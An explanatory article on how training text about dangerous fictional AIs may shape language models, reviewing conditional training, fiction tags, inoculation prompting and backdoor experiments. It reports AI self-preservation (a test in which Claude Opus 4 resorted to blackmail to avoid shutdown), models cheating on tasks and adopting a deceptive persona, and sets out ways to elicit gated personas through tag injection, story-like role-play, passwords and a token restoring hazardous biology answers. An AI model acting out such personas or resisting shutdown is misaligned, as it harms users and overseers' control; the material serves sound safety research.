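# Summoning fictional AI personas in language models through role-play or injected tags

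## Fictional AIs in training text and the proposal to label them

Summoning a fictional AI persona means getting a language model to write or act as a kind of AI that appeared in its training text, such as the murderous computer of a science-fiction film, instead of the helpful assistant its developer intended. Some researchers suspect that stories about dangerous AIs teach models to behave dangerously. A 2025 AI safety proposal would keep those stories in the training data but label them, so that the model learns what bad AIs do but associates that behaviour only with labelled text. However, if someone adds the label to the model's input, the behaviour might return.

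### How a language model learns characters

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it gives high probability to the token that comes next. The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, which uses hundreds of billions of tokens or more, many of them from the web.

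Predicting text well involves keeping track of who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI developer Anthropic, uses the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what each of them wants. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model can simulate in this way personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona more narrowly, as the traits, values and style that persist across documents from one speaker. Someone who is formal at work and casual with friends can still have a single persona, as long as their values stay the same. Fictional machines count as speakers too, so a model can learn to simulate HAL 9000, the computer that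 turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in the same way that it learns to simulate Barack Obama.

Many developers follow pretraining with midtraining, which keeps the same next-token objective but uses a smaller, selected set of documents. In post-training, which comes next, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the parameters to bring the Assistant's replies closer to the ones they want. They may train the model to imitate good replies (supervised fine-tuning), raise the probability of the better of two replies (preference optimisation), or reward replies that succeed at a task, such as code that passes its tests (reinforcement learning). The assistant persona is the character that a chat model presents by default after post-training.

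According to Marks and colleagues, post-training selects that character from the range that pretraining supplied and refines it. Their evidence includes a feature that researchers found inside OpenAI's GPT-4o, which controls the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary pretraining text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines persona vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activity that strengthen or weaken a trait when researchers push along them. The vectors were already present in OLMo-3, an open model, after 0.22% of its pretraining. Post-training changed how strongly the model expressed the traits but did not erase the directions. It is unsettled how much of an assistant's behaviour this account explains, and Marks and colleagues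 leave open whether some of it comes from outside any persona.

### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

Post-training teaches a model early on that its assistant persona is an AI. The model may fill in the rest of the character from what it has read about AIs, much of which is unflattering. Marks and colleagues report a small, odd case in which they started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a fragment about hiding a secret goal, and the model supplied the goal of making paperclips. Paperclips are the stock example in thought experiments about AI takeover, and it is hard to see what in Claude's post-training could have rewarded an interest in them.

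Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (March 2025) that training a powerful model to predict text about powerful models with bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals itself. This is called the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis. "Misaligned" describes behaviour that goes against what developers and users intend. Turner did not ask anyone to stop writing about AI risk, and after a reader raised the point he added a notice that read "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations".

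Some experiments had already suggested that models can act out descriptions of AI in their training text. In one described by Marks and colleagues, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never trained on an example of Pangolin doing so. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* cites a case from a commercial model, Claude 4. Anthropic's report on the model said that during training it sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research, probably because transcripts of that research were in the training data.

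In a 2025 test scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being switched off. The company now attributes this mainly to internet text about evil, self-preserving AIs, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Its statement, quoted by The Next Web (2026), begins "We believe", so this is the judgment of people who know the training data well and not a measurement. A reader of Turner's post pointed to a rival explanation. Evidence had linked a model's talk of self-preservation to a passage about HAL 9000, but the reader noted that the next most influential passage suggested the model could grasp self-preservation without any fiction. Turner told Transformer that the hypothesis is "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real.

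### Keep the text, but label it

Turner listed several possible remedies. A developer could filter the offending text out of the training data, add a large amount of text about AIs behaving well, or control which characters the model associates with itself. The developer could also use gradient routing, which confines what the model learns from chosen documents to a chosen part of the network, or conditional pretraining, which leaves the text in place and labels it.

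Developers would label the text with control tokens, which are markers added to training text to indicate some property of it. In Transformer's account for general readers, a developer would label stories about harmful AIs "bad" and train the model not to draw on them. A fiction tag is a control token that marks text as a fictional or hypothetical depiction of AI. Conditional training, which is training on text paired with control tokens, is meant to teach the model one distribution of behaviour for tagged text and another for everything else.

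Labelling has two advantages over filtering. Transformer estimates that filtering works only if it catches roughly 90% of the problematic text, whereas a model that has seen enough labelled examples may group similar unlabelled stories with them. Labelling also keeps the knowledge in that text available to the model. Several people who discussed Turner's post want to use AI systems to help align later ones, and a system that has never read about deception would be poorly equipped to do that.

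### A controlled test

For most of 2025, nobody had varied this kind of text from the start of pretraining and measured the result. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) did so with 6.9-billion-parameter models. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining, and only the material about AI differed. The unfiltered model got ordinary web text. For the filtered model, the researchers used a blocklist to remove documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines badly, about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with other documents. Two more models got the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs took the misaligned option in one model's documents and the aligned option in the other's. The synthetic documents were written as news articles, research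 papers, science-fiction passages and film plots.

The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor and must choose between passing on its developers' goals and secretly passing on its own. The researchers derived 2,671 of the scenarios from articles and wrote synthetic documents to match them. They held back the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, to see whether any effect would spread. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which a model picks the misaligned action. The last column below gives the rate after post-training, with a standing instruction that describes the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

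| AI-related text in training | Before post-training, article scenarios | Before post-training, textbook scenarios | After post-training, article scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misalignment documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misalignment documents added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Alignment documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

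A model guessing between two options will pick the misaligned one half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that the model prefers to misbehave. On the textbook scenarios, the rate did not rise. The filtered model's lower rate and the 67% rate when the misalignment documents were added late are stronger evidence for the hypothesis. Documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, which extended to scenarios they did not cover.

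Post-training left that benefit intact and narrowed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from 14 points to 6. After post-training, the model that had misalignment documents throughout its training scored 21%, better than the unfiltered baseline's 34%, while the model that had them only in midtraining scored worse, at 42%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to find and suppress in post-training. If they are right, that is a reason to keep such text instead of deleting it.

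Other differences between the models, on traits such as psychopathy and Machiavellianism, mostly disappeared after post-training. A low misalignment rate in the default persona also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. All four models, including the one that had scored 9%, became misaligned when fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial or sports advice.

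The experiment is limited because its scenarios resemble the synthetic documents, each condition had a single training run, and the post-training used no reinforcement learning, which leading developers rely on heavily.

### The objection that pretraining matters little

The main objection applies to that last gap. Critics had told the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, that its scenario about a scheming AI might help to create one. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group's reply, argues that pretraining is "a minority influence" on a model's alignment. The group points out that Claude acts like the assistant Anthropic trained rather than like the Terminator, and even seems to share the company's interest in animal welfare, which most internet text does not reflect. The group also expected reinforcement learning on hard problems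 to grow from between 1% and 10% of training compute to about half by 2026, and guessed that this training would have more influence on values as it grew.

Its empirical evidence comes from a 2025 Anthropic experiment. Researchers trained Claude on fake documents describing Claude as constantly cheating on its tasks, and the model cheated more. But every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour sharply reduced the cheating. The researchers also introduced the documents through fine-tuning, where they stand out far more than they would among trillions of tokens of web text.

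OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a harder test. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained the first on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' alignment documents (about 340 million tokens), the second on the same number of misalignment documents, and the third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not mask the documents' effect.

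On Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though they were closer together and all much better aligned than the smaller models had been. The order did not hold on tests less similar to those scenarios. The conversational tests included deception in real ChatGPT exchanges and a blackmail scenario, and the alignment and misalignment versions scored about the same on all but two of them. The misalignment version did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. On agentic tests, where the model carries out tasks instead of answering questions, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

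This supports the AI Futures Project's objection only for fictional scenarios inserted in midtraining and followed by a good deal of reinforcement learning. OpenAI noted that 340 million tokens may be too few and that the effects of earlier insertion might last longer. Minder and colleagues tested earlier insertion by training models on short first-person reflections about a set of values, either throughout pretraining or only in midtraining, and giving both groups identical post-training. The models that started early made safer choices in moral dilemmas the training had never targeted. Their advantage grew from about 4 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 19 points in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on five times as much text. The post-training was only supervised fine-tuning, however, so nobody has yet shown that values from early pretraining survive the heavy reinforcement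 learning that the objection concerns.

### From a dormant persona to one on call

Most of these measurements concern how a model behaves when addressed as an ordinary AI assistant, so they provide much less information about which other characters it can play. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post argued that in situations far enough outside what post-training covered, a model may go back to playing characters from pretraining. Transformer similarly suggests that a misaligned persona could lie dormant until something triggers it. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) expresses this idea as a score, since a model can show very little of a persona under its default instructions and a great deal when the instructions ask for it.

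Labelling could make that gap easier to exploit. In ordinary web text, depictions of bad AIs are scattered across novels, forum threads and research papers with no common marker. Conditional training adds one and trains the model to link it to the behaviour. The more reliably the label keeps that behaviour out of unlabelled text, the more precisely someone may be able to use the label to elicit it. One reader of Turner's post had a related worry that special tokens could bundle many bad traits together.

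Someone might reach the labelled persona in three ways. The most direct is tag injection, which means placing in the model's input the same token that marked the stories in training. This requires a way to get the genuine token past the software that prepares the input. A person without that access could try wording close to the tag, such as a plain description of what it stands for, but this would work only if the model had generalised from the token to its meaning. The third way is to recreate the fictional frame without the label, by asking the model to speak as a character in a story about an AI. This kind of role-play needs no special access, and it would also work on an unlabelled model if the persona was already there.

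## How a training label makes behaviour conditional

Researchers were labelling training text to control style, sentiment and, above all, toxicity before anyone worried about stories of dangerous AIs. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked how a model could learn from web text full of insults, private addresses and untidy code without reproducing them by default. Their answer was conditional training, and a fiction tag would use an adapted version of it.

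### Two tokens and a threshold

Korbak and colleagues split each document into sentences (or lines, for code) and scored each one automatically. For toxicity, the scorer was a small classifier, and the score R was minus the probability that the sentence was toxic. They put a "good" token in front of each sentence that scored at or above a chosen threshold, t, and a "bad" token in front of the rest. The "bad" token is the negative token, the control token that marks unwanted text.

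A document thus became a string in which tokens (c) and sentences (x) alternate, and training maximised the log-probability of the whole string:

log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

Here π is the probability that the model assigns. This is the usual pretraining objective applied to text with tokens added. By the chain rule of probability, each sentence contributes two terms:

log π(cᵢ | everything before it) + log π(xᵢ | cᵢ, everything before it)

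The first term measures how well the model predicts the next label from the context, and the second measures how well it predicts the sentence once it has the label. Both apply to toxic sentences as much as to polite ones, so the model gets better at writing toxic sentences after the bad token. Unlikelihood training, one of the alternatives the researchers tested, instead lowers the probability of the offending words.

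To generate text, the researchers put the good token first and let the model continue, while preventing it from producing the bad token on its own. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, his doctoral thesis, describes what the model approximates as a Bayesian posterior:

p(x | good) ∝ p(x) × p(good | x)

The first factor is how common a piece of text is in the training data, and the second is the chance that the scorer approves of it. Replacing "good" with "bad" gives the distribution that follows the negative token. The two distributions, weighted by how often each token occurs, add up to the original data, because labelling divides the text between the two tokens without discarding any.

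The threshold determines what the piles contain. With a strict threshold, many mild sentences fall below the line, and the bad token comes to stand for something close to ordinary web text. A lenient threshold leaves only the worst sentences there, which should make the token a stronger trigger. (A trigger is any input feature that switches a model from its default behaviour to another one it has learned.)

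### What the first experiment found

The models in this experiment had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Tice and colleagues' models were about 55 times larger and trained on about 165 times as much text, so the result is mainly of historical interest. Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 samples from each model without a prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after standard training and 0.0011 after conditional training, a thirteenfold drop. Filtering out the toxic documents also worked well, but it reduced general capability more than conditional training did on two of the three tasks. The conditional model roughly matched the standard one on language-understanding tests, which suggests that it learned from the labelled toxic text as well as from the rest.

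Conditional training worked better when feedback started earlier. On the task of not revealing personal information, where lower scores are better, the score was 0.0013 with feedback throughout training, 0.0018 with feedback only in the second half, and 0.0023 with feedback only in the last tenth.

The researchers also used another language model to attack each of their models. It wrote prompts likely to draw out toxic text, kept the ones that worked and used them as examples for the next round. The good token stayed in the conditional model's input throughout. The worst prompts found for the standard model led to an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model. However, the conditional model's scores were still rising after ten rounds. On code style, the single worst prompt degraded the conditional model's output more than the standard model's. A label at the start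 of the input is one piece of evidence about what comes next, and a well-chosen prompt can outweigh it.

### A worked example with a fiction tag

Some invented numbers show how the same logic applies to stories about AI. Suppose that 40% of the AI scenes in a training set are fiction, and the AI does something bad in half of them. The other 60% are non-fiction, where the AI behaves badly 5% of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies without any labels predicts a bad act with probability

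0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23

Now suppose the developer tags every piece of fiction. The model then predicts a bad act 50% of the time with the tag and 5% of the time without it.

Real tagging will miss some stories. If the developer tags only 90% of the fiction, the untagged scenes consist of the missed fiction (4% of all scenes) and the non-fiction (60%). The rate of bad acts among them is

(0.04 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.05) / 0.64 ≈ 0.08

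That is still low. But if someone writes a prompt in the style of a story, with wording 20 times more likely to appear in fiction than in non-fiction, the odds that the scene is fiction go from 0.04 : 0.60 to 0.80 : 0.60, a probability of about 57%. The predicted rate of bad acts then rises to 31%. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of tagging.

| Share of fiction tagged | Plain prompt, no tag | Story-like prompt, no tag | Tag supplied |
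|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 47% | (no tag exists) |
| 90% | 8% | 31% | 50% |
| 99% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 50% |

Tagging 90% of the fiction cuts the default rate by about two-thirds but the story-like rate by only about a third, because the missed stories have little effect until a prompt resembles them. Better tagging closes that gap but doesn't change the last column, which depends only on how badly AIs behave in the tagged stories. In the first row, a story-like prompt produces a rate of 47% in a model trained without labels, almost as high as the tag produces in a model trained with them.

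The arithmetic assumes a model that reproduces the frequencies exactly. In the bottom row, such a model treats a missing tag as proof that the text is not fiction, even if it reads like a story. A real network in that case has never seen an untagged story, but it may well respond to the resemblance anyway. The table could also overstate the risk of imperfect tagging because, as Transformer suggested, a model may group the stories that the developer missed with the tagged ones.

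This tag also differs in design from the tokens that Korbak and colleagues used. They labelled all but a random 1% of sentences with one token or the other. Without either token, an ideal version of their model would produce the ordinary mix of text, including toxic sentences, so the developer has to supply the good token every time. A fiction tag marks only one kind of text. Its absence signals normal behaviour, so the developer doesn't have to add anything to users' input.

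### Using the label as a detector

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a one-sided label of this kind in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness and inserted a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in unsafe passages, but never in safe text. The tags amounted to 5% of each unsafe passage's length, which worked better than 3% or 10%.

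Because the tag appears in the middle of harmful passages, the model learns to predict it from the preceding words. The tag's probability therefore estimates how harmful the text has become so far. Maini and colleagues used this estimate in Safe Beam Search, a decoding method for choosing the model's output. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial continuations, or beams, extends each with likely next tokens, and retains the most probable results. Safe Beam Search also computes, for each extended beam, the probability that the tag would come next. It discards the half of the beams with the highest tag probabilities, then picks the most probable of the remaining beams.

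Korbak and colleagues gave the model a label and sampled text to fit it, whereas Safe Beam Search scores candidate text by how well the label fits it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of text given a label depends on the probability of the label given the text. A model that can predict the tag from harmful text has therefore learned much of what it needs to write such text when the tag comes first.

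The headline result needs some care. Before any instruction tuning, the standard model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model 11%. That drop belongs to the whole recipe, which also included rewriting harmful pages with explanatory context, dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and educational text about ethics. A separate comparison gives some idea of what each part contributed. The researchers fine-tuned each model on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to wear away safety training, and then measured how often attacks succeeded:

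| Pretraining data | Attack success after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same plus the harmfulness tag | about 8% |

The last step is the best available estimate of the tag's own effect, though it probably also includes the effect of the decoding method. When the researchers used standard pretraining and introduced the tag only during instruction tuning, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time. The second row supports labelling over filtering, because the model that saw only the safest text did worse than the one trained on everything.

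In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the same measures at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60%. The later starts often gave the safest models with ordinary sampling, but starting at the beginning worked best with Safe Beam Search. Using tags from the beginning also produced the cleanest separation between safe and harmful text in the network's internal activity, as measured by a simple classifier trained to tell them apart. That separation lets a decoder steer away from harmful text, but it could presumably also help someone steer towards it.

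### Labels in ordinary words

A label can be a plain-language instruction instead of a special token. In inoculation prompting, developers put a request for an unwanted trait before the fine-tuning examples that display it. They remove the request when they deploy the model, hoping that the model will then not show the trait. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated this with a harmless case, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without a label, the model learned both habits. When every example began with a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) saying that the model always speaks Spanish, the fine-tuned model answered in English, often in capitals. When the label mentioned capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

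The proposed explanation is that the label makes the trait unsurprising. Training changes a network in proportion to how badly it predicts the examples. If the prompt has already led the model to expect Spanish, training on Spanish answers does little to change how it responds to other prompts. The capital letters are still unexpected, so the model learns to use them on other prompts too.

In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) put the idea in rough mathematical form. Let T(M, C) be the amount of a trait that model M shows in context C. Training pushes T(M, C) towards the level that the training signal favours. If the labelled context already brings the model close to that level, the model has little left to learn. Prompts that elicit a trait strongly before training should therefore suppress it better afterwards, and the researchers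 found that they do.

Prompts that elicit harmful traits can be hard to find. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to elicit bad advice or broad misalignment often failed, perhaps because the untrained model refused. The most effective of ten rewordings was a label that asked the model to role-play a villain.

Another of Tan and colleagues' experiments shows that a persona's name can work as a label. They first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to speak German when told it is Alice and Spanish when told it is Bob. They then fine-tuned it on more German answers. When those answers came with a standard helpful-assistant prompt, the model began speaking German as Bob too. When they came with the prompt naming Alice, it kept speaking Spanish as Bob. If the researchers skipped the first stage, the German spread even when the prompt named Alice, because the model had nothing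 to associate with her name. The effect was weaker in another version, where Alice's habit was writing in capitals.

The same method can also weaken a backdoor, a behaviour that training has tied to a trigger and that stays hidden without it. Tan and colleagues built one by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a special string in the user's message, and 6,000 examples of secure code without the string. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions only when the string was present. They repeated the training with a system prompt saying that the assistant was malicious only when the user's message contained an unusual token. In tests without that prompt, the string lost most of its effect. The prompt did not need to name the string, and the researchers did not need to know which examples contained it. Prompts that called the assistant evil or unusual,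 but mentioned no trigger, weakened the backdoor much less.

This probably did not erase the link between the string and the behaviour. A simpler reading is that training made the behaviour depend on both the string and the system prompt. Other results from Tan and colleagues also suggest this. They trained models on insecure code under a label describing a malicious assistant, which was meant to confine the resulting trait to that context. The models almost never showed broad misalignment by default, but test prompts that resembled the label easily brought it back.

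How well a label confines a trait depends partly on what the model sees in training without the label. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compared putting the inoculation prompt on every training example with giving some examples a neutral prompt instead. Averaged over six set-ups, models trained on the mixture showed less of the unwanted trait when the label was absent, and varied neutral prompts worked better than a single one. But in a set-up about poetic style, a single neutral prompt made the trait show up more without the label.

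### When the model loses the qualifier

All of these methods rely on the model connecting a text's content to its label, but the model may learn only the content. In negation neglect, a model trained on statements with qualifiers such as "the following is false" learns the statements without the qualifiers. With a fiction tag, the model would learn that AIs resist being switched off, but not that this came from a novel. The gated behaviour would then appear even when its label is absent, which is called a boundary leak.

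In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply models accept false facts from training documents. In their main method, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a falsehood as true, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. They began each document with a neutral tag and mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages. Without these two measures, the model brought up the false fact in answers to unrelated questions. With them, it mostly stopped doing so, but it still believed the fact and used it when writing recipes or code for an oven. Telling the model that its training had included something false, and that it should answer from first principles, reduced the belief only slightly. The tag and the web pages limited when the model mentioned the fact but did not make the belief itself conditional.

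When Slocum and colleagues supplied falsehoods only in a system prompt, the model used them in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. Its internal activity for these falsehoods also still differed from its activity for things it had genuinely learned.

Labels in ordinary words can lose part of their meaning in training. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on lists of numbers written by another model that had been told to love owls. This kind of training can pass on the preference even though the lists never mention owls. A label about loving owls and a label about hating them both blocked the transfer, but a label about loving birds did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the attitude towards owls. In the insecure-code experiment, even a test prompt stating that the model writes *secure* code brought back some of the misalignment. *Inoculation Midtraining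 with Learned Neologisms* (2026) likewise found that negating a label often failed to stop the behaviour associated with it.

The training objective helps to explain this, because a label improves the model's predictions only where the same preceding words would continue differently with and without it. The label is informative at the start of a story, but after a few paragraphs the text is obviously about a murderous computer and the label adds almost nothing. A network that ignores the label from then on predicts the rest of the story about as well. If no unlabelled text contradicts what the story implies about AIs, nothing in training forces the network to make that knowledge depend on the label.

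Training can make a behaviour depend on a label when the model needs the label to produce that behaviour. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), the tag contained the statement that the model was supposed to accept. The researchers measured how strongly the network's internal activity registered a statement as false. In the original model, the reading was 0.534 for false statements inside the tag and 0.007 for true ones. After training on tagged documents, the readings were almost identical, at 0.013 and 0.010. The same false statements registered as much more false outside the tag, so the model's acceptance of them depended on the label.

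A fiction tag adds little information, since it only identifies a genre that the reader could recognise anyway. To make a model's behaviour depend on the tag, a developer would need untagged text in which AIs face the same situations as in the stories but act differently. Documents about well-behaved AIs, like the ones Tice and colleagues added to their training data, could supply that contrast if left untagged.

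## Giving the model the token that marks unwanted text

In theory, a conditionally trained model should produce unwanted text when given the negative token, because training taught it to. How strongly it responds depends on which text carried the token and on what else in the training data predicted the same behaviour. In experiments from 2026, supplying a token fully restored the gated behaviour in some cases and changed almost nothing in others.

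### The bad token in the first experiments

Korbak and colleagues reported no text generated under their bad token. They wanted clean text, so they put the good token first every time they sampled from the model, even for programming problems.

Their settings suggest that the bad token would have been a fairly mild trigger. In the experiments on personal information and code style, the threshold was zero, so a single detected name or formatting error put a sentence or line in the bad group. For toxicity they list a threshold of 0.00056, so presumably any sentence with more than a 0.056% probability of being toxic got the bad token, which could include many harmless sentences.

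We can roughly estimate the toxicity of text under the bad token from the gap between the standard model's average toxicity (0.0141) and the conditional model's average under the good token (0.0011). If half of all sentences carried the bad token, their average toxicity would be about 0.03. If only a tenth carried it, the average would be about 0.13. Both figures are well above normal, but most of the text would still be inoffensive.

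### A token that restores hazardous answers

Lee, Han and Yun (2026) supplied the token in *Mark, Don't Erase*. They wanted a model to keep its knowledge of hazardous biology but refuse to share it. They first took models already trained as assistants and continued pretraining them on 5,000 biology documents mixed with 10,000 general ones. Software scored each biology sentence by whether its wording was closer to laboratory manipulation or to clinical medicine, and the researchers put a new token before the 40.5% closest to laboratory manipulation.

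They then fine-tuned the models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the hazardous material, with the token directly before each answer. They also included 500 of the same questions without the token, each followed by a refusal, and about 7,000 ordinary examples. The table gives the models' accuracy on a public benchmark of hazardous biology questions, where guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Before this training | Token placed before the answer | No token | Token in the user's message |
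|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.2% | 80.4% | 10.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 69.8% | 70.7% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 75.8% | 72.9% | 9.9% | 3.5% |

Supplying the token before the answer restored almost all of the original accuracy. Scores without it were below chance because the models mostly refused to answer. Qwen declined 86.3% of the questions without the token and none with it.

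The token's effect depended on its position, because fine-tuning had linked it to answers only at the start of the assistant's reply. When the researchers put it at the end of the user's message instead, all three models refused more often than they did without it. Llama also refused 99% of general-knowledge questions.

Lee and colleagues also examined which stage of training gave the token its effect. They converted the network's internal activity near its final layers into word predictions, with and without the token. After the full training, the token made "Sorry" and "Cannot" less likely and "virus" more likely. When they left the token out of the biology documents and introduced it only in fine-tuning, it still suppressed "Cannot" but no longer raised "virus". Fine-tuning had made the token suppress refusals, and the marked documents had linked it to biology. A fiction tag that appeared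 only in pretraining would have the marked documents but not the fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues report no model trained that way, so their figures probably overstate what such a tag could do.

In one experiment, they varied the share of correct answers under the token from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge under the token also tended to be better, by default, at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones about viruses (rank correlation 0.54 across 24 training runs). This suggests that weakening the token by teaching wrong answers under it would tend to make the default assistant worse at telling hazardous questions from harmless ones.

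### Clean examples and a diluted trigger

In those experiments, only the token distinguished questions to answer from questions to refuse. *Don't Inoculate Everything* examined labels that describe the unwanted behaviour in words, and later added a token to them. It addresses training data in which nearly every example shows both a trait the developer wants and one they don't. In the financial set-up, for instance, the answers used precise technical terms but recommended reckless investments.

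Ordinary inoculation prompting adds the inoculation prompt to every example, but the paper's method, stratified inoculation prompting, gives the few clean examples other system prompts. Some of these prompts were neutral, some stated an irrelevant fact, some asked for the opposite of the unwanted trait, and some told the model to reject the request for it. The researchers took a clean subset of 5%, about 250 examples, and repeated it until it filled a quarter of the training run. The other three-quarters kept the inoculation prompt.

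They tried this on six combinations of model and traits, with three training runs for each. The last two columns show boundary leaks, measured as the unwanted trait's average score from 0 to 100 under prompts that did not ask for it. Both methods used the same 5% of clean examples.

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait | Leak, ordinary method | Leak, stratified method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | Introducing itself | Sycophancy | 50.7 | 25.3 |
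| Qwen2.5 (7B) | French | Capital letters | 31.1 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Stating its confidence | Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | Historical context | Dangerous extreme-sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 |
| OLMo 2 (32B) | Technical terms | Reckless financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | Advice that depends on circumstances | Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 |

The trait leaked less in every set-up, but prompts could still elicit it. In the French set-up, the model trained with the stratified method scored 90.6 for capital letters under the exact inoculation prompt. It scored only 14.0 under other requests for capital letters, so the trait depended more on the prompt's wording than on its meaning.

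The method also works less well when its clean examples contain unwanted answers. When the researchers swapped unwanted answers into 5% of the clean examples, which affected only about 60 of the 5,000 training positions, the average leak rose from 22.4 to 29.7. Corrupting half of them raised it to 58.9. Stories that a developer failed to tag could similarly weaken a fiction tag. The opposite mistake, putting clean answers under the inoculation prompt, had almost no effect on leaks.

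The researchers turned that second mistake into a technique called backdoor dilution. They deliberately replaced 5%, 25% or 50% of the unwanted answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The unwanted trait weakened under that prompt roughly in proportion to the share replaced, so replacing half of the answers removed about half of the effect. The model kept the wanted trait, and average leakage of the unwanted trait under other prompts stayed about the same or fell slightly.

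The earlier arithmetic about fiction tags also implies that a label's effect depends on how often the unwanted behaviour occurs in the text that carries it. A tag that covers all fiction about AI would already be partly diluted because some fictional AIs behave well, while a negative token reserved for misbehaving AIs would not be. Dilution is also a limited defence, since a model that gives dangerous advice half as often when prompted still gives it.

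### Adding a password

In their other extension, password-locked inoculation, the researchers tried to make the inoculation prompt insufficient by itself. They added a clause saying that the prompt applied only when a rare string, the password, was present. They paired every unwanted answer with this prompt and the correct password. They paired some clean answers with the inoculation prompt and either a wrong password or none, and the rest with other kinds of prompt, also without the correct password.

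The researchers then tested the prompt and the password separately and together. The scores below, rounded to whole numbers, measure the unwanted trait. "Neither" means a plain helpful-assistant prompt, and "password only" means the same prompt with the correct password.

| Unwanted trait | Neither | Password only | Inoculation prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 24 | 46 | 23 | 75 |
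| Capital letters | 5 | 3 | 7 | 87 |
| Poetic style | 14 | 30 | 12 | 70 |
| Dangerous extreme-sports advice | 24 | 26 | 26 | 88 |
| Reckless financial advice | 21 | 30 | 21 | 91 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 25 | 55 | 32 | 97 |

The inoculation prompt without the password had little effect, which is unsurprising because training had paired that combination with clean answers. The models had never seen the password without the inoculation prompt. Adding it alone made almost no difference for capital letters and extreme sports, but raised the score by about 30 points for medical advice and about 22 for sycophancy. In those two cases, the models had apparently come to partly associate the password itself with the unwanted behaviour, although the clause around it described it only as a condition.

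Altered versions of the password, such as one in capital letters, usually did no better than a wrong password. The exception was sycophancy, where putting brackets around the password gave a score of 40 (95% confidence interval 21 to 68).

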